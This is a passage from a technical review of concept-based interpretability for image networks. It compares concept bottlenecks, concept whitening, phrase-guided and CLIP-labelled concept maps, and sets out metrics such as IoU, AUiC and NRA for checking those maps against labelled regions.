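Losch and colleagues tried the bottleneck at several depths in two segmentation networks, PSPNet and the newer MS-OCRNet. They measured the results by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes.

| Position of the bottleneck | Channels it replaces | PSPNet mIoU | MS-OCRNet mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
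| None | – | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| Early | 512 | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Middle | 1,024 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| Late, before the context module | 2,048 | – | 77.3% |
| After the pyramid module | 4,096 | 74.7% | – |

PSPNet's pyramid module pools the maps over regions of several sizes and adds the results to the channels, so that each cell has information about its surroundings. The loss is larger there probably because few layers remain after the module to recombine the 70 scores. The 2019 experiments used a different training procedure but showed a similar pattern, with a bottleneck just before the final classification reaching 65.1% and one in the middle reaching 76.2%.

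An early or middle bottleneck is accurate, but its answers are harder to trace to concepts than SIAM's. SIAM adds up contributions from its maps, so a reader can follow each concept to the final score. With an early or middle bottleneck, many non-linear layers separate the concepts from the answer, so a reader can see that the network detected a wheel but not how the wheel led to the answer "bus".

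#### How much the concept names matter

In the earlier study, Losch and colleagues also varied the number of concepts after the pyramid module. With all 377 concepts, they reached an mIoU of 76.4%, slightly above the 76.2% that PSPNet reached after the same amount of extra training. The mIoU fell to 76.0% with 162 concepts, 72.8% with 70, 65.1% with 36 and 26.0% with 6.

Losch and colleagues then compared concepts relevant to streets with irrelevant ones. The relevant concepts gave better results in small sets, but with 86 concepts the difference was negligible. They suspect that a set this large contains more concepts than the task needs. That may be true of the relevant concepts, but it does not explain why parts that never appear in a street work as well. The later layers must be using the exact values of these channels to get information other than whether the named parts are present.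 The random concepts of Mahinpei and colleagues had a similar effect on digit recognition.

#### Why a softmax on the outputs did so much damage

The training loss applies a softmax, but the version of the network in the table passes on the raw scores. When Losch and colleagues also applied a softmax to the outputs, the mIoU after the pyramid module fell from 74.7% to 43.0%. They do not explain the drop, though it may follow from how the softmax is computed.

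A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 4, 3 and 2 in one cell and −4, −5 and −6 in another produce the same probabilities, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, even though all three parts score high in the first cell and low in the second. The softmax also compresses differences among the parts that don't have the highest score. For example, scores of 6, 1 and −1 become 0.992, 0.007 and 0.001, and swapping the last two scores changes their probabilities by only 0.006.

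This matters because the 59 parts don't cover everything in a street scene. For instance, the list has no part of a traffic sign, so for a cell on a sign, the softmax must divide a total probability of 1 among parts such as wheels, legs and windows. Later layers can learn from raw scores that a certain pattern of low scores means "sign", but the softmax removes much of that pattern.

The damage seems to come from combining a softmax with categories that people fixed for another purpose, although the very small inputs may also have made the later layers harder to train. A blocked gradient cannot be the cause, since the second stage of training sends no updates through the frozen bottleneck. A softmax is not always harmful. Losch and colleagues also built bottlenecks without concept labels, whose channels pass through a softmax and at test time allow only one active channel per cell in each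 group. These reached between 75.4% and 77.5% after the pyramid module. They train together with the later layers, so the network can learn categories that suit the 19 classes.

If this explanation is right, the raw scores pass on much information that the concept names do not describe, so the 74.7% overstates how well one can segment a street from the 70 named parts and materials alone.

#### Deleting a concept

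One test gives direct evidence that the predictions depend on the named channels. Losch and colleagues set all positive scores for building-related concepts to zero and reran the later layers. With the bottleneck in the middle of the network, the overlap for "building" fell from 91.4% to 0, while "car" fell only from 93.9% to 93.2%. Removing the car-related concepts reduced "car" to 0 and "truck" from 81.1% to 5.6%. Removing the bicycle concepts reduced "motorbike" from 63.2% to 11.6%, plausibly because both have wheels and handlebars.

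With the bottleneck after the pyramid module, "building" kept an overlap of 25.5% when its concepts were removed, so other channels there must also carry evidence of buildings. The test cannot show that the "window" channel responds to windows, because a channel that responded to any part of a façade would produce the same result.

### Sets of example images

Concept whitening avoids the expense of pixel labels because it needs only a set of example images for each concept. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) took its examples from COCO, a collection of photographs with boxes around 80 kinds of object, and cropped each photograph to the box. The images for "airplane" therefore show little else. The boxes help to prepare the examples, but training never compares an activation map with an object's position.

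#### Whitening and rotating

The method replaces a batch normalisation layer, a common component that gives each channel a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Concept whitening also removes the correlations between channels. Let $z$ be the list of all channel values in one cell, $\mu$ the average list and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the channels vary together. The whitened values are

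$$\psi(z) = W(z-\mu), \qquad W^{T}W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

For example, suppose two channels $a$ and $b$ each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, with variances of 3.6 and 0.4. Dividing each by the square root of its variance gives two whitened channels.

Whitening does not determine the channels uniquely, because one can rotate the axes of the whitened space in any direction and the values remain uncorrelated with a variance of 1. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to assign the meanings. They look for an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects the space without stretching it, and choose its columns $q_j$ so that the examples of concept $j$ score as high as possible on axis $j$:

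$$\max_{Q}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\,\in\,X_j} q_j^{T}\,\psi(z(x)) \qquad \text{subject to}\quad Q^{T}Q = I$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of $n_j$ examples of concept $j$. The layer outputs $Q^{T}\psi(z)$. The constraint prevents the method from raising the scores by lengthening the axes or pointing two of them in the same direction.

In a convolutional layer, the whitening treats every cell of every image as one observation, so the output is again a set of maps. But the objective needs one number per map. Chen and colleagues considered the mean, which suits colours and textures that cover the whole picture, and the maximum, which suits objects that occur in one place. They chose to combine the two by shrinking the map with max pooling and using the mean of the smaller map as the score. For example, a 4×4 map with a single 4 and zeros elsewhere has a mean of 0.25 and a maximum of 4.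 Max pooling over 2×2 windows leaves 4, 0, 0 and 0, which have a mean of 1.

#### Alternating between two goals

Training alternates between the final task and the concepts. For 20 batches of ordinary images, $Q$ stays fixed while the network learns its classes, and running averages keep $\mu$ and $W$ up to date. The network then processes a batch of examples for each concept, and only $Q$ changes. An ordinary gradient step would spoil the rotation, so the method uses a formula called the Cayley transform:

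$$Q \leftarrow \Big(I+\frac{\eta}{2}A\Big)^{-1}\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{2}A\Big)\,Q, \qquad A = GQ^{T}-QG^{T}$$

where $G$ is the gradient and $\eta$ the step size. The product of the two brackets is itself a rotation, so $Q$ remains orthogonal after every step.

The concept examples thus rotate the axes without training the features, whereas SIAM's concept labels train the whole concept block. If the features cannot represent a concept, the axis aligns with the nearest substitute. When Chen and colleagues whitened the second layer of a network, the images with the highest "airplane" scores showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis responded to warm colours. In the 16th layer, the top images showed the right objects. But a photograph of a sunset also scored higher on the "airplane" axis in the deeper layers, and the researchers suspect that the network was using the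 sky to detect aeroplanes.

#### What whitening costs

The new layer hardly changed classification accuracy. Chen and colleagues inserted it into networks that already recognised 365 kinds of scene and trained them for one more pass over the data. They averaged the results over different layers and random sets of three concepts. Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 53.9% for ResNet18 and from 53.6% to 53.3% for VGG16, and rose by 0.2 points for ResNet50 and DenseNet161.

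This is less impressive than it sounds, because the layer is not a bottleneck. Only $k$ of its channels have names, and the network can still use all the others. Chen and colleagues test whether the named channels matter by shuffling one named channel's values among the test images and dividing the new loss by the old one. A ratio near 1 means the class does not depend on the concept. The class "airplane" had a ratio near 1 for the concept "bedroom" and a much higher one for "airfield".

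A second drawback is that real concepts are correlated, so two uncorrelated channels cannot both match their concepts exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest allowing correlations within groups of related concepts. For a single pair, the loss may be small. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.5, each channel can still have a correlation of 0.97 with its own concept. If the concepts have a correlation of 0.8, the highest correlation both channels can reach is 0.89. The loss may be greater for landscape concepts such as "climbing", "rugged" and "natural", which come in larger groups, because each channel must be uncorrelated with several others.

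The researchers also tested whether supervision alone would separate the concepts. They trained an ordinary network with an additional loss that made its first few channels classify seven concepts, then compared images using the values of all the channels in the layer. They divided the average similarity between images of different concepts by the average similarity between images of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 for an ordinary network, 0.85 with the additional loss and 0.35 with whitening. They conclude that whitening is crucial for pure concepts. But the additional loss supervised only a few of the channels compared, so the ratio is little evidence of how pure those few were, which is what matters for a network like SIAM.

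The method accepts any property for which someone has collected examples, including properties that have no location in the image. In a study of skin lesions, the concepts were "size of at least 10 mm" and "patient under 20". The method will also produce a map for the patient's age, but it is hard to say what a bright region in that map would mean.

### Phrases from image descriptions

Designers can also take concepts from written descriptions instead of compiling a list by hand. Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning*, used the bird photographs from the earlier sections. Each photograph has ten descriptive sentences, from which a program extracts nouns with their adjectives, such as "orange beak". For each species, the program keeps the 20 phrases that are frequent in that species' descriptions and rare in those of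 other species. This produced 398 phrases for the 200 species.

As in SIAM, a 1×1 convolution and average pooling produce a map and a score for each phrase. A weighted sum of the scores predicts the species. A label $z_k$ is 1 if phrase $k$ appears in the description of the photograph. The loss has three parts:

$$L = L_A + 0.4\,(L_u + L_m)$$

$L_A$ penalises wrong species predictions. $L_u$ is the same binary cross-entropy as SIAM's concept loss, except that the method first subtracts the average of the pooled values. $L_m$, the mapping loss, is new.

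#### Matching maps to words

Wickramanayake and colleagues introduced the mapping loss because phrases often occur together. Most training photographs of birds with red legs also showed a white patch, so the labels barely distinguish the two. Without the mapping loss, the channel for "red leg" responded to white patches, and the one for "green head" responded to yellow beaks.

To compute this loss, the network turns each map into a short list of numbers $e_k$ and each phrase into a list $u_k$ of the same length, starting from the sum of its word vectors. It compares them by cosine similarity. One term requires a map to resemble its own phrase more than any other:

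$$L_s = \sum_{k:\,z_k=1}\ \sum_{k'\neq k}\max\big(0,\ \cos(e_k,u_{k'})-\cos(e_k,u_k)+1\big)$$

The other compares the photograph with a random one, the counter-image, that lacks the phrase. With $e'_k$ for the counter-image's map,

$$L_c = \sum_{k}\max\big(0,\ \cos(e'_k,u_k)-\cos(e_k,u_k)+0.5\big)$$

where the sum covers the phrases that only the first photograph has. If the similarities are 0.8 for the photograph and 0.5 for the counter-image, the gap of 0.3 is too small and the loss is 0.2.

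The researchers checked the ten photographs that activated each channel most and counted how often the highlighted region matched the phrase.

| Losses | Species accuracy | Regions that match the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| $L_A$ | 73.3% | – |
| $L_A + L_u$ | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| $L_A + L_m$ | 74.9% | 61.9% |
| $L_A + L_u + L_m$ | 80.1% | 84.1% |

The improvement from 78.8% to 84.1% may come from the words in the phrases, since the mapping loss uses the same labels as $L_u$ and no positions. "Red leg" and "black leg" share a word, so their phrase vectors are similar and the loss favours similar maps for the two. Because a map's numbers $e_k$ depend only on where and how strongly the channel responds, channels for legs may learn to respond in similar places. Wickramanayake and colleagues did not test this.

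#### More accurate, with more information

The concept losses made the species predictions more accurate, whereas the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues lost accuracy on the same photographs. The gain comes partly from the additional information in the descriptions, and the phrases are unusually helpful because the program selects them for telling species apart. With a stronger network, the advantage over class activation mapping fell from 9.8 points to 1.1. The method does not need many descriptions, since accuracy was still 78.9% when the researchers grouped each species' photographs into five clusters of similar images and used a single description for each cluster.

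Descriptions, like the Geograph tags, are incomplete, so training counts a beak as absent if the writer did not mention it.

To produce an explanation, the network multiplies each pooled value by its weight, as in a class activation map, and then applies a softmax to turn these contributions into percentages. For one flower, "heart-shaped petals" received 98% and "white petals" 1%. The softmax exaggerates such differences, turning contributions of 5 and 2 into 95% and 5%. It also gives a small positive percentage to a contribution that counts against the class.

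Wickramanayake and colleagues also froze all but the last layer of a network that had learned parts of six kinds of animal, then trained that layer on five new kinds. The network classified 96% of the photographs correctly, using "horn" for deer and "pointed ear" for foxes. Despite this accuracy, it mistakenly used "beak" for polar bears, because a bear's nose can look like a beak from some angles.

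### Labels from a vision-language model

CLIP can label concepts without human annotators. Earlier label-free methods used it to score whole images, which again gives no positions. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) uses it to score regions, which provides the position labels that SIAM lacks. The paper's model is called SALF-CBM (spatially-aware and label-free concept bottleneck model).

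A language model first lists concepts for each class: the features most important for recognising it, the things most often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Filtering left 370 concepts for the bird photographs, 2,544 for the scene dataset Places365 and 4,741 for ImageNet.

To label the positions, the researchers use the fact that drawing a red circle on an image shifts CLIP's description towards whatever is inside the circle. They make 49 copies of each training image, each with a circle at a different point of a 7×7 grid, and compute the cosine similarity between every copy and every concept text. This gives each image a 7×7 grid of scores per concept. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so labelling it takes more than 60 million runs of CLIP, but it only has to be done once.

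#### The loss

A 1×1 convolution then learns to reproduce these grids from the maps of an existing network. For concept $m$ and grid position $(h,w)$, let $p$ be the list of CLIP's scores at that position over all training images, and $q$ the list of the network's values. The method subtracts the mean from each list and cubes every entry, which gives $\bar p$ and $\bar q$. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{m}\sum_{h,w}\frac{\bar q_{mhw}\cdot\bar p_{mhw}}{\lVert\bar q_{mhw}\rVert\,\lVert\bar p_{mhw}\rVert}$$

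Suppose CLIP's scores for "wheel" at one position are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.24 in three images. The deviations from the mean are 0.04, −0.02 and −0.02, and their cubes are in the ratio 8 : −1 : −1. Cubing therefore concentrates the training on the strongest matches. If the network produces 5, 2 and 2, its cubed deviations have the same ratio, so the similarity is 1. If it produces 2, 2 and 5, the similarity is −0.23.

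As a result, adding a constant to the network's values or doubling them changes nothing, so a value of 0 in the maps has no fixed meaning, unlike in SIAM. Benou and Riklin Raviv therefore measure each pooled concept relative to its average over the training images. This makes a typical image the reference point for each concept's contribution, which avoids the problem of SIAM's absent "metal".

The loss also compares different images at the same position, never two positions in the same image, so it doesn't directly require the "wheel" map to be higher on the wheel than on the sky. As in SIAM, that difference must come partly from weight sharing, because one convolution serves all 49 positions. The training signal is still much richer than an image-level label, since CLIP's scores vary by position.

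#### Accuracy

For the final task, the method pools the maps and takes a weighted sum, either with all concepts or with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The second version is easier to interpret because only a few concepts affect each class.

| Network | Final layer | Birds | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | Sparse | 75.96% | 38.46% | 74.35% |
| Earlier label-free model without positions | Sparse | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
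| SALF-CBM | Sparse | 74.35% | 46.73% | 75.32% |
| Original network | Full | 76.70% | 48.56% | 76.13% |
| SALF-CBM | Full | 76.21% | 49.38% | 76.26% |

The full version outperforms the original network on the two larger datasets, which Benou and Riklin Raviv call remarkable. The number of concepts makes this less surprising. On these datasets there are more concepts than the original network's 2,048 channels, so the concept layer need not lose any information. With average pooling, each concept's score is a weighted sum of the original pooled channels, and the prediction is a weighted sum of those scores. The full version could therefore imitate the original classifier almost exactly, whatever the concepts are called. On the birds, where 370 concepts replace the 512 channels of a smaller network, accuracy fell slightly. The sparse results are better evidence that the concepts are useful.

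To test the maps, the researchers trained a version of the model with the ImageNet class names as its concepts and compared its maps with outlines of the objects in 4,276 images. It labelled 76.9% of pixels correctly as object or background, against 73.0% for the best of six post hoc methods. It also had the highest mIoU, 58.3% against 55.8%, but came second on average precision. The test covers only whole objects, not the parts and properties that make up most of the model's usual concepts and are harder to locate.

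#### Errors the labelling model passes on

People who label images can be asked what they saw, but SALF-CBM defines "wheel" as whatever CLIP scores highly for that text. Random errors in the scores largely cancel out over many images, but the convolution will learn consistent errors as if they were correct.

The surroundings of a circle are a likely source of error. CLIP processes the whole image, which Benou and Riklin Raviv regard as an advantage of the circle over cutting out the region, but a circle on an empty patch of road can then receive a high score for "wheel" because there is a car nearby. The circles are also large, so the labels blur small parts. In an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size, each circle is 64 pixels across and neighbouring ones are only 37 pixels apart. The researchers chose the circle size and the grid by classification accuracy, which need not favour precise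 positions.

*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025), which uses CLIP for a different method, reports that CLIP also tends to respond to the most prominent thing in an image and has difficulty with finer concepts. This would make the labels least reliable for small parts and subtle textures, where position labels would be most useful.

Some of the concepts have no visible position. In one example, SALF-CBM classified a traffic light as a parking meter, and the maps showed that it had found street signs where the traffic lights were. The researchers raised two other concepts in that region, "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color", and the model gave the right answer. Maps are useful because they allow such local corrections. But no photograph can show the ability to change color, so the map for that concept must depend on something else that CLIP associates with the phrase. It is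 also unclear whether CLIP confused lights with signs or the convolution failed to reproduce CLIP's scores. Comparing the maps with CLIP's grids would distinguish the two, but only human labels could reveal that CLIP had confused lights with signs.

### Leaving the network unchanged

All of these methods alter the network that makes the prediction. A year after SIAM, Arendsen, Marcos and Tuia (2020), two of whom had worked on it, tried a post hoc method on the same beauty scores. In *Concept Discovery for The Interpretation of Landscape Scenicness*, they objected that a semantic bottleneck is rigid because someone must choose the concepts in advance and find labels for them.

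They kept a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fixed and ran the labelled images of Broden through it. For each concept, a linear classifier learned to separate about 40 images that contained the concept from 200 that did not. The classifier's weights form a concept activation vector $c_j$, and the score of concept $j$ in image $i$ is

$$s_{ij} = c_j\cdot a_i + b_j$$

where $a_i$ is the list of the image's 2,048 pooled channel values and $b_j$ is a constant. They discarded concepts with a classification accuracy below 75%, which left 628 of 1,091. They then calculated Kendall's $\tau$ between each concept's scores and the crowd's ratings of the ScenicOrNot photographs. Canyons (0.47), cliffs (0.43) and islands (0.41) had the highest values, and buildings (−0.39) and streets (−0.37) the lowest.

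This covers far more concepts than SIAM's 33 and needs almost no training. But no network used these scores to predict beauty, so the correlations describe the photographs and their ratings and do not explain any prediction. In the canyon result, for example, the vector probably responds to steep, rocky ground in general, since Britain has few canyons. The scores also come without maps, although applying $c_j$ to each cell before pooling would produce them, as in interpretable basis decomposition.

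Arendsen and colleagues also looked for concepts without any labelled images. They aligned the concept vectors with word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together, using 302 concepts that had both. This gives a word such as "outcrop" a position among the images based on its neighbouring words. "Outcrop", "archipelago" and "wilderness" correlated strongly with beauty, and the photographs that scored highest for "outcrop" showed rock formations near the coast. The method could help designers find concepts that their list lacks, but the results need checking by eye, because "bass", whose nearest labelled concept was "guitar", was also among the ten most scenic words.

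CE-FAM adds the maps that these concept vectors lack, again without changing the classifier. Kuroki and Yamasaki attach a small branch to an image classifier and train it to reproduce CLIP's list of numbers for each image from the pooled channels of several layers. The similarity between the branch's output and a concept text is the concept score $S$. To find the region, they ask how much the score would change if each activation map $A_k$ changed slightly, and use the answers as weights:

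$$R = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \beta_k A_k\Big), \qquad \beta_k \propto \sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(i,j)}$$

The method fuses many channels into one map per concept, in keeping with Fong and Vedaldi's results. It computes a map for each layer and keeps the one from the layer that most affects the concept score. On the researchers' own measure of overlap, the fused maps of a ResNet50 scored higher on objects, parts and materials than two methods that pick single channels, but lower than both on colours.

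Kuroki and Yamasaki measure a concept's contribution by replacing the 20 channels that matter most to it with an average value, one at a time, and recording how far the class score falls. In one example, a classifier labelled an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. The concept "yellow" counted strongly against the correct class, and when the researchers covered the yellow regions, the classifier identified the bird correctly.

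In CE-FAM, the concept scores come from an added branch and the classifier never uses them, so a concept and a prediction are linked only by the channels they share. A channel that matters for "fish" may also respond to water, and replacing it removes both. CE-FAM can therefore only estimate a concept's effect, while SIAM allows a map's contribution to be subtracted exactly. However, CE-FAM explains the predictions of the original network, which keeps its full accuracy.

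The table compares the methods with SIAM. Each entry in the last column uses that method's own task and measure, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable between rows.

| Method | Source of the concept labels | Information about position | Effect on the final task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIAM, trained jointly | People label whole photographs | None | Error in beauty scores 2.3% higher |
| Supervised semantic bottleneck | People label pixels | A label for each marked pixel | PSPNet's mIoU 0.2 to 2.9 points lower |
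| Concept whitening | Sets of example images | Boxes for cropping the examples, none for the maps | Accuracy from 0.6 points lower to 0.2 higher |
| Guided concept learning | Phrases from people's descriptions | None | Accuracy on birds 6.8 points higher than without the concept losses |
| SALF-CBM, full final layer | CLIP scores circled regions | A 7×7 grid of machine scores | Accuracy 0.5 points lower on birds, 0.8 higher on Places365, 0.1 higher on ImageNet |
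| Concept vectors of Arendsen and colleagues | People's labels in Broden | None, and no maps | None, because no prediction uses the scores |
| CE-FAM | CLIP scores whole images | None, the regions come from gradients | None, because the classifier stays the same |

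## How concept maps are checked against their concepts

A concept map can fail in several largely unrelated ways. The network may not detect the concept in the photographs the map is meant to explain. It may detect the concept but mark the wrong part of the picture, or it may mark the right part because of something elsewhere in the scene. Researchers test for these failures separately, and a map that passes one test can fail another.

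### Presence in photographs of the final task

SIAM learned its concepts from SUN photographs, so its average precision on SUN does not measure how well it detects them in British landscapes. To test this, Marcos and colleagues drew 90 ScenicOrNot photographs, ten at random from each one-point interval of the beauty scale, and had four people label them with the same 33 concepts. None of these photographs was used for training.

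| Network | Scenicness RMSE | Scenicness τ | Average precision on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 1.23 | 0.747 | – |
| SIAM, concept block frozen | 1.68 | 0.526 | 0.449 |
| SIAM, trained jointly | 1.22 | 0.700 | 0.501 |

This set over-represents very ugly and very beautiful places, which raises both the RMSE and $\tau$, so neither is comparable with the results on the ordinary test photographs. The average precision of 0.501 is also not comparable with SIAM's 0.418 on SUN, because average precision depends on how common the concepts are in each set.

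Marcos and colleagues compare the 0.501 with the four annotators' average agreement of 0.496. They conclude that the network matches human agreement and that users can trust the bottleneck. But the paper does not define agreement or explain how four people's labels became the single set needed for average precision. If two annotators each find a concept in 20 of the 90 photographs, and 10 of these are the same, their agreement depends heavily on how it is measured.

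| Measure of agreement | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of photographs with the same label | 0.78 |
| Share of one person's positive labels that the other also gave | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance | 0.36 |
| Average precision of one person's labels against the other's | 0.36 |

The 0.496 is probably not the first of these, since coin tosses would score 0.5. Even if it were an average precision, the comparison would favour the network, because the network can rank all 90 photographs from most to least likely, while a person answering yes or no only sorts them into two groups. The similar scores of 0.501 and 0.496 are therefore poor evidence that SIAM detects concepts as well as people do.

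The comparison between the two versions of SIAM is sounder, because it uses the same photographs and labels. Marcos and colleagues take the rise from 0.449 to 0.501 as a sign that the improvement on SUN carries over to British landscapes. But joint training could also have raised the score by shifting the "rugged" channel, for example, towards "beautiful". In this sample, water, "rugged" and "hiking" went closely with high beauty scores, and most man-made concepts went with below-average ones, so the shifted channel would still rank rugged photographs near the top. This effect is especially strong in a sample that covers the whole beauty scale evenly. A gain on trees, grass, clouds and farming would be more convincing, because they were much less tied to beauty, but the paper reports only the average over all 33 concepts.

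As on SUN, average precision depends only on the means of the maps, so it does not test where their high values lie. Marcos and colleagues checked positions only by eye, and noticed that way that the maps often do not match the photograph.

#### A comparison with land cover

Nobody had labelled the ScenicOrNot photographs with the 102 concepts of the follow-up network, CSIB, so Marcos and colleagues mapped where in Great Britain each group of concepts was most active and compared the result by eye with the 2012 edition of CORINE, a European land-cover map. The mountain groups overlapped with bare soil and rock, and the group that includes snow and ice was most active in the Scottish mountains. Groups of man-made concepts coincided with towns, and those for water activities were most active along the coast and in the northwest, where there are many lakes.

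This comparison would expose a gross failure, such as an "ocean" group that was active far inland. But it averages over many photographs, which hides errors in individual ones, and it cannot distinguish properties that occur in the same places. Photographs of mountains tend to have rock, steep slopes, few buildings and high beauty scores, and a channel for any one of these would produce much the same map of Britain. A map of the predicted beauty scores would have helped. If those scores fit the mountains as well as the mountain groups do, the groups' fit is little evidence about the concepts.

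### Overlap with the labelled pixels

To test positions, someone has to mark where each concept is. The usual measure of agreement is then intersection over union, or IoU. With $M$ for the cells in which the map reaches some threshold and $L$ for the cells that people labelled,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}$$

In this small map for "road", the road occupies the three bold cells:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2&1\\0&3&\mathbf{5}&2\\1&4&\mathbf{6}&3\\0&1&\mathbf{2}&0\end{pmatrix}$$

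At a threshold of 3, the map marks five cells. Two of them lie on the road, and the marked and labelled cells together number six, so the IoU is 2/6, or 0.33. A threshold of 5 leaves only the two highest cells, both on the road, and the IoU rises to 2/3. A threshold of 2 marks the whole road along with five other cells, for an IoU of 3/8. Because the same map can score differently at different thresholds, a fair comparison between maps needs a rule for choosing the threshold.

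#### Network Dissection's fixed threshold

Bau and colleagues set the threshold of channel $k$ so that its activations exceed it at 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarge each map to the size of the image and add up the pixels of all images before dividing:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

False alarms in images without the concept also lower the IoU, because they enlarge the union. The channel counts as a detector of concept $c$ if its IoU is above 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and set without explanation, and that even the best examples shown by Bau and colleagues reach an IoU of only about 0.3.

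The fixed 0.5% explains at least some of this. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and a channel marks only 0.5%, the channel can cover at most a tenth of the concept, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.1. Once a concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no channel can reach 0.04. These limits are approximate because the sums leave out images that have no labels of the relevant kind. In a collection of landscapes, clouds or grass could easily cover that much, and a perfect map would fail the test. The rule does less harm when only comparing networks. Bau and colleagues report that IoU thresholds other than 0.04 changed the number of detectors but not the order of the networks.

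With concept supervision, the channels already have names, so researchers can check the maps by running the matching procedure without the names and seeing whether it recovers them.

#### The inspectability curve

Losch and colleagues ran this check on their street-scene bottleneck, and ordinary IoU often recovered the wrong name. The channel trained for hair matched "torso" best, with an IoU of 0.07, the one for lampshades matched "painted", and the one for wood matched "brown". They blame the size of the concepts. If a concept covers two pixels and the map marks one of them plus one wrong pixel, the IoU is already down to 1/3. For a concept that covers thousands of pixels, one wrong pixel makes no difference. Their remedy is to average the IoU of the concept with the IoU of everything else, where $\bar M$ and $\bar L$ are the unmarked and unlabelled pixels:

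$$\text{mIoU} = \frac12\left(\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}+\frac{|\bar M\cap\bar L|}{|\bar M\cup\bar L|}\right)$$

In an image of 100 pixels, the two-pixel example now scores $\frac12(1/3+97/99)$, or 0.66.

The new procedure also drops the 0.5% rule and uses whichever threshold gives the highest mIoU for each pair of channel and concept. The old rule fails for channels that output only 0 or 1, because it can set the threshold at 1, which no value exceeds. In one bottleneck of this type, Network Dissection's procedure could assign a concept to 4 of 25 channels, and the new one assigned a concept to 20.

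With these changes, the channel for lampshades matched "shade" (0.58) and the one for wood matched "wood" (0.53). The hair channel matched "person" (0.57), with "hair" second (0.55). These scores are less impressive than they look, because a map that marks nothing in the 100-pixel image would still score 0.49 by getting the background right. For a small concept such as hair, an mIoU of 0.55 means an ordinary IoU of only a little over 0.1. That is still higher than the 0.07 that "torso" won with the first time, so the balancing cannot be the only reason for the better names. The new way of choosing thresholds probably contributed.

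To summarise a whole layer, Losch and colleagues take the best mIoU of each channel, $s_k$, and plot the share of channels that reach a cut-off $\xi$ as $\xi$ goes from 0.5 to 1. Twice the area under this plot is the Area Under inspectability Curve, or AUiC:

$$\text{AUiC} = 2\int_{0.5}^{1}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[s_k\ge\xi]\,d\xi = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\,2s_k-1)$$

Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side comes from integrating for each channel. A channel with an mIoU of 0.5 or less adds nothing, and one with an mIoU of 1 adds the maximum amount. Four channels with best mIoUs of 0.57, 0.58, 0.53 and 0.53 would have an AUiC of 0.105. The measure doesn't need an arbitrary cut-off such as 0.04, under which a network with mediocre channels can get a perfect score. On Broden, concept supervision raised the AUiC of late layers from under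 0.05 to as much as 0.2, a large improvement but still far below the maximum of 1.

The AUiC does not measure whether a channel matches the concept it was meant to learn, so the hair channel's match with "person" counts toward the score. With supervised channels, replacing $s_k$ with the mIoU for each channel's intended concept would be stricter.

The measure also gives optimistic results because it uses the labelled pixels to choose thresholds, and a person looking at a heat map does not have those labels. Losch and colleagues measure how much the choice of threshold matters by dividing the average result over all thresholds by the result at the best ones. This ratio, a measure of stability, was between 0.05 and 0.10 for their supervised bottlenecks, little or no better than for the original network. It was about 0.94 for bottlenecks whose channels output only 0 or 1. A supervised map may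 therefore fit its concept well at one threshold and badly at most others.

#### Correcting for the size of the region

Size causes a different problem if we average over thresholds within each image, as Kuroki and Yamasaki do in their evaluation of CE-FAM. They keep the top $n$% of a map's values, compute the IoU for each $n$ and take the area $A$ under the resulting curve. Large regions then score well with no effort. If the thresholds are evenly spaced and the concept fills half of the image, a random map reaches an area of about 0.31. For a concept that fills a tenth of the image, even a perfect map reaches only 0.28. Their normalised region accuracy, or NRA, therefore measures how far a map has come from random to perfect:

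$$\text{NRA} = \frac{A-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

In the example, a map for the large concept with an area of 0.40 has an NRA of about 0.3, while a map for the small concept with an area of 0.20 has an NRA of about 0.6.

CE-FAM's maps for a ResNet50 had an average NRA of 0.24 on Broden's objects, parts, colours and materials, and 15% of them scored above 0.5, which Kuroki and Yamasaki count as a hit. When they took four candidate maps per concept and used the labelled pixels to pick the best one, the average rose to 0.36 and the share of hits to 25%. For whole objects in ImageNet photographs, the average was 0.61 and the share of hits was 74%, so success with objects is a poor guide to success with parts and materials.

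The hit rate is included because an average can leave out concepts that a method misses. CLIP-Dissect, which assigns concepts to single channels, finds no channel for some concepts, and its average NRA excludes them. For a smaller network on the ImageNet objects, CLIP-Dissect had a higher average NRA than CE-FAM (0.56 against 0.49) but only about half the hit rate (26% against 53%).

Another of their measures, the energy-based pointing game, is the share of a map's total value that lies on the labelled region. The map for the road concept above has a total of 31, with 13 on the road, so it scores 0.42. A map with all its value in a single road cell would score 1, even though it would miss two thirds of the road. This is a drawback if the aim is to outline the road, but pointing to the right place may be enough for a small part such as a bird's throat.

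### The position of the peak

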